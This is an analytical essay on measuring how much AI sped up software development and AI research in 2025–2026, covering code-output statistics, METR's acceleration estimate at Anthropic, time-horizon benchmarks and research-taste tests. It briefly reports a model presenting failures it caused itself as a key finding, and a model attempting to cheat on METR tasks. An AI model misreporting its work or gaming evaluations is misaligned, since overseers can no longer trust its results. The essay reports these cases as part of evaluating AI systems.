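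The 180% is an average of each developer's percentage gain. When less active developers gain more, this average is much larger than the growth in total output. In the researchers' example, one developer goes from one commit a week to two, and another from 100 to 110. Their average gain is 55%, but together they produce only 11% more. The least active developers gained the most in the study, so the 180% doesn't mean that GitHub's developers as a group made 2.8 times as many commits.

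The stages also cover different groups of developers, which weakens the comparison between them. The percentage change in releases covers only developers who had released something before adopting the tool, and most hadn't. Among adopters of GitHub's own autonomous agent, the calculation for commits included 57,377 people, but the one for releases included only 7,335. If developers who regularly publish software are more established and gain less from AI at every stage, this difference between the groups explains part of the fall from 180% to 30%. Releases also vary in size, so a developer who puts twice as many features into each one produces more software without raising the count.

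These problems probably don't explain the whole decline, because it also appears within a single generation of tools. Agents that work alongside a developer raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. The increase in pull requests is well above the 24% at Microsoft, but many of the GitHub developers had only occasional public projects, while Microsoft's engineers were active professionals who already had AI tools.

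### Where the work piles up

Someone has to check that new code works, read it, combine it with other people's changes and decide when the program is ready to release. If code arrives faster but these steps don't speed up, unfinished work piles up. The maintainers who reviewed AI code for METR would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that had passed automatic tests, so testing alone can't clear the backlog.

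Demirer and colleagues describe this with a formula for how much of a gain at one stage reaches the next, assuming that people's effort at the next stage stays the same:

gain at the next stage = (θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here A is the factor by which incoming work has grown. The share θ measures how strongly the stage's output depends on that work. If θ is 0.5, 1% more incoming work raises the stage's output by about 0.5%. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more incoming work can make up for a shortage of human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which means more work can hardly make up for such a shortage, and ρ is therefore −3.

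If θ is 0.5, doubling the incoming code raises the stage's output by 21%, and tripling it raises output by 24%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output by only 26%. In practice, a team can move people from writing code to reviewing it, so the limit is less strict than the formula implies. Demirer and colleagues call the assumption of fixed effort a significant simplification.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that human code review also became a bottleneck there as the company's engineers produced more code, and that staff now have far more ideas and new tools than they can pursue. Anthropic has an AI reviewer read every proposed change first. When the company ran it on past changes, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of claude.ai. Human reviewers would still have had to find the rest.

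One senior developer at Microsoft told Murphy-Hill and colleagues that a coding task often took five to ten clarifying prompts to the agent, plus several more to point out errors. Each round took 10 to 15 minutes, which left the developer time to review other people's code. Although the agent was slow to finish its task, it let this developer shift effort towards code review, where work tends to pile up.

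Another bottleneck may be getting people to use the software. Demirer and colleagues found a sharp rise in new apps on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store since mid-2025, a smaller rise on Google Play and little change on the open-source download site SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase on any of the four platforms, and a larger share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them. The data also exclude software that companies build for themselves, where AI could be more valuable because users are already waiting for the software.

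### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

AI companies have more data on their own work than outside researchers do, and better access to new models. At Anthropic, the amount of code merged per engineer per day was flat from 2021 to 2024, but in the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times as high. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

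Kwa, a researcher at METR, asked how much more research this would imply if the new lines were as good as the old ones. He began with a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. Other work includes thinking, writing and discussing results. If β is 0.5, doubling the code without doing any more of the other work multiplies research output by √2, a 41% increase. An eightfold rise in code is three doublings, so it multiplies research output by 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

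| Quarter | Code per person, relative to 2021–2024 | Implied research output |
|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 times |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 times |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 times |

Amdahl's law gives a lower figure: if half of a researcher's week was coding and that half becomes eight times as fast, she finishes the same work 1.78 times as fast. Kwa's figure is higher because it measures value uplift, not just speed uplift. His researcher still codes for half the week and produces eight times as much code, and he assumes that the additional code helps her research, though each extra line helps less than the one before.

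### Why substitution hardly matters

The Cobb-Douglas formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work. The real value could be lower, if more code is of little use without more thinking, or higher, if researchers can replace much of the thinking with quick experiments. Kwa repeated the calculation with a formula that allows any constant elasticity:

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Research output |
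|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

The last column barely changes because the calculation has to fit the observed eightfold rise in code. If code can't replace other work, researchers respond to faster coding by spending less time on it. An eightfold rise then requires coding to have become extremely fast, which frees a lot of time for everything else. If code can replace other work, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up per hour produces the same rise.

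The range is this narrow partly by coincidence. Near an elasticity of 1, small changes in the elasticity have almost no effect when output has risen by a factor of about 7.4 (e²), which is close to eight. If the amount of code had risen twentyfold, elasticities from 0.5 to 2 would multiply research output by 3.4 to 6.0.

The share of time spent coding matters far more. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, though he is quite uncertain about it. At 30%, the eightfold rise implies 1.9 times as much research, and at 70% it implies 4.3 times. The developers in Microsoft's 2024 survey spent only 11% of their time coding, which would give 1.26 times. AI researchers may well code more. Anthropic could narrow the range a great deal by publishing how its staff spent their time before they had agents.

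Kwa's reasoning is also hard to reconcile with Demirer and colleagues' estimated elasticity of 0.25. In his formula, that value would require coding to have become about 270 times as fast per hour. The two elasticities don't measure quite the same thing, since Demirer and colleagues' applies to stages of producing software and Kwa's to a researcher's choice between kinds of work. But if human effort is as hard to replace in AI research as in open-source software, an eightfold rise in equally useful code is close to impossible, and much of the new code must be worth less than the old.

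### Wordy and barely useful code

AI may use more lines of code to do the same thing. Kwa looked at the ten programmers in METR's 2025 trial who had done tasks both with and without AI. Their finished pull requests added an estimated 1.83 times as much code when AI was allowed (range 1.22 to 2.57). If Anthropic's code had become longer by the same factor, the real increase would be about 4.4-fold and the implied increase in research output 2.1-fold.

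But wordiness probably can't explain most of the recent growth. AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when output was 2.5 times the old level. To account for the rise from 2.5 to 8 times, newer models would have to be much wordier than the previous ones, and Kwa's impression is that they aren't. He is less sure about people's habits, because researchers who no longer have time to read the code may let it become longer.

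Some of the new code may do something new but of little value, such as the project diagrams and duplicate analyses that METR's own staff make with AI. If five of every eight lines at Anthropic were worth a tenth as much as ordinary code, the total would be worth 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 times the old output, and research output would rise by only 1.9 times. Kwa's formula already assumes that extra code is worth less and less, so he would deduct more only if researchers write more low-value code than is good for their research, for example because they enjoy it.

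AI probably also speeds up unimportant code more than important code. In another version of the model, Kwa assumed that the speed-up for high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up for low-stakes code. For instance, if low-stakes code becomes 22.6 times as fast to write, high-stakes code becomes 2.8 times as fast. This assumption lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7 times. Applying the wordiness factor of 1.83 as well lowers it to between 1.8 and 2.1 times.

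However, all these calculations assume that AI helps only with code. If it also made the other half of the work 1.3 times as productive, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.2. Kwa's own central guess is about 2.5 times, and he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

AI progress speeds up by less than researchers' productivity does, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa cites a rough rule from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the pace of research rises with labour to the power 0.55. By that rule, researchers who are 2.83 times as productive make progress 1.77 times as fast with the same computers, and they would need to be 3.5 times as productive to double the pace. This could explain why Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling its overall progress, even though its staff were merging much more code.

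### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

A more direct way to look for faster research is to measure how quickly a company's models improve. METR did this at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They studied benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, along with data on training compute (the computing power used to train models), staff numbers and AI use. They also held about 15 interviews, but didn't try out the unreleased models. METR accepted no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

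The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports METR's finding that scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Unreleased models affect this estimate, which *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares with an earlier figure of about 1.7 that did not include the latest internal models.

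The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume how difficult the benchmark tasks are relative to one another. Other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR offered two possible reasons: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. In the first case, Anthropic's acceleration would be partly an artifact, because scores that were too low before October 2025 would make the later rise look steeper.

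Most of the METR team concluded from all the evidence that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the actual figure were 1.3 or three times. Mowshowitz writes that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

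METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. For October 2026, METR's rough guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times, since 80% of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7. If the pace is 1.4 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.3 times.

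The 1.7 figure is close to what Kwa's estimate implies. Researchers who are 2.5 times as productive would speed up progress by a factor of 2.5^0.55, or about 1.7. But the 80%, the 2.5 and the 0.55 are all judgments with wide margins of error, and Kwa's estimate is for the spring while METR's is for October, so the match only slightly raises confidence in either estimate.

In an interview, one researcher said that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now tried many more ideas. In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Even if the answers were accurate, a quickly programmed experiment may still have to wait for a free computer, and it may not lead to a better model.

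Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This conclusion is notable because much of the gain in open-source software disappears between code and releases, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis.

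Anthropic's public estimate was a little more cautious. Brinsa reports that in August the company said AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. In the private version of the same document, the company's central estimate was just below twofold, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, but readers of the public version could easily have assumed a much lower figure.

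## Longer and less checkable tasks: agent measurements in 2026

METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before applies to well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to measure because a program can score them. In 2026 the best models began to solve nearly all of METR's tasks of this kind, so METR needed longer ones. It also started testing work that only a person can judge.

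### How the models outgrew METR's tasks

The tasks behind METR's original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR enlarged its collection in January 2026, and the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. This made the estimates for strong models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimated times for the rest.

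The new tasks also made the trend steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which raised the growth rate from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year. METR's estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, lowering the early end of the trend line and raising the late end. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. Changing the tasks can therefore alter the measured rate of progress by a fair amount, even when the models are mostly the same.

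The enlarged collection was adequate for only a few weeks. On February 20, METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart, with a horizon of 14.5 hours and a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. In March it corrected the mistake in its curve-fitting. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the corrected horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

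With so few long tasks left unsolved, one more success or failure can change the estimate a great deal. Suppose the longest tasks in a collection are ten that each take a person 16 hours, and the chance of success falls with length as in the earlier worked example (b = 0.6). Using only those ten tasks, the horizon would be:

| 16-hour tasks passed | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 16 hours |
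| 6 of 10 | 26 hours |
| 7 of 10 | 43 hours |
| 8 of 10 | 79 hours |
| 9 of 10 | 203 hours |

Passing six of the ten tasks instead of five raises the estimate by 60%, while passing nine instead of eight raises it by about 155%. If the model passed all ten, the data would set no upper limit. METR's actual calculation uses every task, and the many shorter ones constrain the lower end of the interval more tightly. A model with a six-hour horizon should fail about a third of three-hour tasks, so if it rarely fails them, its horizon is probably longer. METR did not have a comparable number of 50-hour or 100-hour tasks to test the upper end.

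On May 8, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted the model's attempts to cheat.

Longer tasks are expensive to make. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting task design. If that raised the measurable limit from 16 hours to 32, it would cover one more doubling, which would take models less than four months at the rate METR reported in November.

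### METR's November 2026 update

In November, Kinniment and colleagues published results from a new suite of harder tasks. On those with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. Horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The growth over a year is:

growth per year = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

A doubling time of 3.6 months gives tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the original seven months. Over two years, growth is about a hundredfold compared with elevenfold. The post *METR Time Horizons* had already calculated tenfold annual growth from METR's January figures. It forecast that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt tasks and favouring the kinds of attempts that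 score well.) METR's November rate shows no such slowdown yet.

The 27-hour figure doesn't fit well with the earlier estimates. If Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February, nine months of doubling every 3.6 months would have produced about 68 hours by November. At the same rate, 27 hours in November implies just under five hours in February, slightly below the interval Cotra reports. METR may have overestimated Opus 4.6's horizon, or the new tasks may be harder than earlier tasks of the same length. Either way, it would be a mistake to treat the two figures as one trend. A longer comparison gives a more consistent picture. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was about an hour in early 2025, and going from one hour to 27 takes 4.75 doublings, or roughly one every four and a half months.

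These numbers are hard to interpret, as Cotra's forecasts show. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, and in March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she called her forecasts for software much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her January forecast, although it comes from different tasks.

Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization tasks, where the aim is to improve a measured result such as a program's speed. Models did worse when the work required more judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes two such tasks. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful, and they scored philosophical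 arguments less well than people did.

A count of useful evaluations can miss progress, because a hopeless design and a nearly useful one both count as zero. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also getting better at hard-to-score tasks, so the current weak results don't mean that models have stopped improving.

It is less clear whether they are improving equally fast on such tasks. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that progress has accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI points out that AI companies have deliberately targeted these subjects, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easier. A fourth measure showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed one.

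### Horizons inside AI companies

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that METR-style horizons greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real work. He compares them with data OpenAI and Google have published on tasks inside their own companies. For September 2026, Naam puts the 80% horizon of the best models at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 and nine minutes. When he compares estimates for the same models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

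The 26.7 hours is Naam's inference from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not a METR measurement. It is an 80% horizon, whereas METR's 27 hours in November is a 50% horizon. If 80% horizons are still about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, METR's tasks would give an 80% horizon of about five and a half hours, which is 27 times OpenAI's figure instead of 133 times.

Some of the remaining gap may come from whose time the companies count when they measure a task's length. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's maintainers on the same tasks. If OpenAI measures tasks by how long its experienced staff would need, that difference alone could reduce the ratio from 27 to between 1.5 and 5. Naam is probably right that METR's horizons are a poor guide to how much of an expert's day an agent can take over, but differences in definition could explain most of the factor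 of 133.

### Freelance projects and office work

Paid work provides a more direct test. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The index has 240 projects in 23 fields, according to a reader's comment on *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). The best agent initially succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In a set of 240 projects, the best result rose from six successes to about 99 in 13 months.

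This is strong evidence that progress has not been limited to work that a program can score. But a client who hires an agent still has to find out whether her project is among the 41% or the 59%, and unlike the evaluators, she doesn't have a professional's finished work to compare with the agent's result.

Hong and colleagues tested agents on work that Epoch AI's employees do regularly, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research projects. They graded the results against the same requirements they would apply to an employee's work. In October 2026, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the employee standard.

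Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that an agent can do 65% of the job. If a task had ten requirements and a model had an independent 65% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten only about 1% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, but the example shows how a model can do most things right and still rarely produce finished work. Some requirements are also much easier than others. Models could suggest promising research directions, for instance, but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

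In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low an output limit for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, although its own set-up had caused them. In a design task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's style, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one.

The Remote Labor Index and Epoch's test are less contradictory than they appear. Epoch reports the average share of requirements met and compares it with the standard for employees, while the index counts each successful project. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Removing it makes sense if the aim is to find out what AI still can't do, but a test that drops tasks once models can do them will tend to show models failing, however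 many tasks they have taken over.

The work also differs, because freelance clients usually write instructions for an outsider, whereas an Epoch employee knows what the organisation's charts look like and what a colleague will find convincing. METR found a similar contrast between contractors and maintainers, and agents again seem to do better on work that an outsider could do.

### Choosing experiments

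AI did much better in a test of one part of research judgment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight unpublished problems in AI research, such as selecting the data for training a language model. The problem was set, but participants decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. They described each experiment to a coding agent, which ran it and reported the result. Everyone used the same agent, so programming skill mattered little. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip for AI work, and had to finish within five days.

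The researchers recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two attempted each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt as the standard. They then measured how efficiently each model used its computing time:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed ÷ computing time the model needed for the same score

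If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts', which was presumably mostly their pay.

Since December 2025, the multiplier of the best models has doubled every 3.0 months, compared with every 14.0 months before. But their final scores relative to the expert's have doubled only every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration. Both can be true if improvements get harder to find as a run goes on. A slightly better researcher may then reach the expert's final score in half the time and gain only a few more points in the other half. The multiplier matters more if a company wants the same result with less computing, and the final score matters more if it wants a better result than it could get before.

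Jaffe and Sherburn looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions and found that every major component already existed in the literature. The same was true of the experts' submissions, 72% of which combined existing methods. The problems may not have required an invention, so the results provide little evidence about whether models or experts would be better at producing one.

The experts were better at deciding whether an improvement was real. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts with the strongest attempts first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. GPT-6 Astra similarly failed to check a result at Epoch, when it treated a faulty set-up as a discovery.

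### Speed of feedback, scoring or the task itself

TasteVal's problems have clear, reliable scores, which may be why models did so well. To test this, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and all scores from the models on four of the eight problems. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few problems, both drops could be due to chance. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts could see their scores.

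Both models were less efficient when the scores were hidden, but Opus 5.0 was still more than nine times as efficient as Opus 4.5, compared with eight times when the scores were visible. This suggests that models perform worse without a score but don't improve more slowly from one generation to the next, though the comparison covers only two models and four problems. The Remote Labor Index supports this, since its scores rose quickly even though people have to judge the work. A lack of automatic scoring therefore can't fully explain why models did poorly at designing evaluations for METR or charts for Epoch.

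Another possibility is that models are good at solving a problem someone gives them but bad at choosing one. TasteVal doesn't test that choice, but Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) do in *IdeaTaste*. They gave six models the research literature in four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 research proposals. They compared the proposals with papers that people published in those areas between January and August 2026.

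Zhong and colleagues used the similarity between human papers as the human level, since even these match one another only partly. The models reached about 26% of that level for the literature they cited and 18% for their ideas. Because a model with excellent but unusual ideas would also score badly, the researchers asked experts to judge proposals and real papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Those that no human paper resembled did worst, so it is unlikely that the low similarity scores were mostly due to good ideas that people had overlooked.

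The models often took up the same problems as human researchers, with similar motivations, but rarely arrived at the same concrete methods and research plans. Hong and colleagues saw the same pattern at Epoch, where models had promising directions but weak experiments. This seems to contradict TasteVal, in which the best model chose experiments more efficiently than experts.

Feedback could explain why the two results differ. In TasteVal, a model could try an experiment, see the score and adjust its next one. In IdeaTaste, it had to write a whole plan without testing any of it. Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of experiments before seeing the results. The best models closed only about half of the gap between simply repeating the previous score and making the best prediction possible given random variation. Poor predictions do little harm when ideas are easy to test,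 but a proposal has to be good before anyone runs it. The same applies to METR's evaluation-design task if a model can't find out what METR's staff will consider useful until it has finished.

Differences between the models could also explain part of the contrast. Zhong and colleagues tested six models, including small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, while TasteVal's best result came from one of Anthropic's strongest models. Running Opus 5.5 on IdeaTaste would show how much of the weakness disappears with a better model. TasteVal's scores usually arrive within ten minutes, and Jaffe and Sherburn could test how much this fast feedback matters by delaying the scores by a day or more.

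## Whether the measurements show step changes

Several changes to AI tools between 2022 and 2025 could each have made them abruptly more useful. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the first widely used chat model, in November 2022. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, began with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, according to *2025*, the programmer Simon Willison's review of that year's language models (Willison 2025). Companies train these models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Anthropic introduced its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 made coding agents much more reliable.

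| Ingredient | Arrival | Measurements that bear on it | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat models | November 2022 | METR's time horizons, for a few models | No clear break |
| Reasoning | September 2024 | Time horizons and three benchmark indices | A jump and a steeper trend on three of the four |
| Coding agents | February 2025 | METR's two trials, neither from before the arrival | Faster work in the later trial, at an unknown date |
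| Models that made agents reliable | November 2025 | Time horizons, paid freelance projects, code output | Fast growth, but no clear jump in ability |

The evidence is weakest for chat models. Nobody ran the same trial before and after ChatGPT's release, and support agents were already resolving 15% more issues with a GPT-3 tool in 2020 and 2021. A single straight line on a logarithmic scale fitted METR's time horizons from GPT-2 to early 2025, but only a few of the fitted models came from the years around ChatGPT's release, so a modest jump in 2022 or 2023 could easily have gone unnoticed.

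### The case for steady growth

Ryan Greenblatt argued in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, August 2025) that progress had been fairly steady. At the start of the year, he had thought very fast progress was plausible because companies were spending far more on reinforcement learning and preparing much larger training runs. With such progress, the best models might have reached a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. METR estimated GPT-5's at 2 hours 17 minutes. The difference is 1.8 doublings, or about a year of progress at the historical rate, so the step he had thought plausible was very large. Several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had produced no such jump.

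He did find somewhat faster growth, with horizons doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. But he noted that the data could also reflect a one-time jump, with OpenAI's o3 raising the level and progress then returning to nearly its old rate. A few months of model releases were not enough to show whether the growth rate had changed.

Greenblatt expected the horizon to double about every 170 days from then on. At that rate, it would have grown from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes to about 15 hours by November 2026, but METR reported up to 27 hours. Reaching 27 hours takes 3.6 doublings, or one about every 130 days. This comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between, but it suggests that the faster pace of early 2025 continued rather than returning to the old rate after a single bump.

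Progress may also have been slower in ordinary work than on benchmarks. Naam reports that between June and October 2026, the length of real internal tasks OpenAI's models could finish grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict. That is evidence against a general jump during those months, though it covers only five months at one company.

### The case for a bend in 2024

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested eight growth curves on four measures of AI ability. Any curve with enough free parameters will fit past data, so the researchers fitted each curve only to data from earlier AI models and checked how well it predicted the next six months. They then added one more observation and repeated the test.

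On three of the measures (METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and the Epoch Capabilities Index), the best predictions generally came from two separate straight lines, one for models without reasoning and one for models with it. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

The result held when Epoch AI adjusted for the growing number of releases. Without that adjustment, a company that splits one large improvement into five small releases can seem to be progressing faster. But on any single measure, several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, so progress may have sped up gradually rather than suddenly when o1 arrived.

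The test also cannot isolate reasoning as the cause, because companies increased reinforcement learning, let models write out their reasoning and gave them more computing power per question, all within a few months. The fourth measure, an index based on a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML, followed one straight line throughout. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and no outside tools, so they may have little chance to use what the new training taught them. If so, the bend is real but limited to work in which an agent can try things and check the results.

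Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more fundamentally that nobody has a scale on which equal distances represent equal improvements in ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes an S-shaped relation between a model's ability and its benchmark score. On that curve, rising from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of ability, and rising from 50% to 88% as two. Another curve might fit the scores just as well but give different distances. Researchers also design benchmarks to distinguish between the models of their time, so a change in benchmark design could change the trend in several series at once. Lewis therefore thinks the 2024 acceleration in time horizons and in the index may be a shared artefact rather than a real change confirmed by two measurements.

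This weakens the case for a bend but doesn't refute it. A shared error is possible, but Lewis doesn't show that one occurred. Epoch AI's mathematics index, which uses results on individual questions, also showed the same pattern.

The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic since October 2025 may be another bend. But by December it would have put Anthropic only about two months ahead of its old trend, so it can't by itself explain why some programmers felt that everything changed that month.

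### The claim of a threshold in December 2025

The best-known of those programmers is Andrej Karpathy, a former AI researcher at OpenAI and Tesla. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026), he wrote in January 2026 that agents had crossed a "threshold of coherence" the month before. He had gone from writing about 80% of his code by hand in November to leaving about 80% to agents in December. A month after that account, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote more emphatically that agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

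Karpathy's account is good evidence in one respect, because he had been a sceptic. In an October 2025 interview, part of which appears in *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*, he called agents' code a mess and "not net useful". But he was describing a project he had designed in an unusual way, and the agents kept replacing a routine he had written with a standard one. Agents probably do worst on such code. If his projects in December were more ordinary, the models improved by less than his change of mind suggests.

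His account is also more about how he works than how fast he works. A programmer can hand most of her typing to an agent without finishing much sooner. He described the main effect as being able to take on more, including projects that would not have been worth the effort before. That is a gain in value, but nobody measured its size.

Others noticed a change in the same weeks. The blog post *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describing a "step function improvement" since December, though he has an obvious interest in people believing this. The amount of code merged per engineer at Anthropic more than doubled from the last quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. Microsoft's engineers began using command-line agents in early January.

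But people may have changed their habits later than the models changed. Willison (2026), in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, recalls that Opus 4.5 came out on November 24, that he and many others tried out the new tools over the December holidays, and that they were ready to use them for real work in January. A holiday that gave thousands of programmers free time in the same two weeks would make adoption look more sudden than the improvement in the models.

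METR's time horizons show no clear jump at that point. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. With a doubling every 4.3 months, METR's estimate in January for models released since 2023, the expected figure for Opus 4.6 was 7.2 hours. The formula for months ahead of trend gives:

4.3 × log₂(12 ÷ 7.2) = 3.2 months ahead

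The interval for Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model could be anywhere from two months behind the trend to almost 14 months ahead of it. The uncertainty in Opus 4.5's horizon widens that range further. Cotra preferred to look at the tasks themselves. Of 19 software tasks that METR expected to take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once, but only four reliably. This is impressive, but it fits a fast trend about as well as it fits a jump.

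### How steady progress can feel abrupt

In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, Willison (2026) suggests that incremental improvements can explain an apparent step change. He regards Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 as incremental improvements on earlier models, but thinks they crossed an "invisible line" beyond which agents were reliable enough for daily use.

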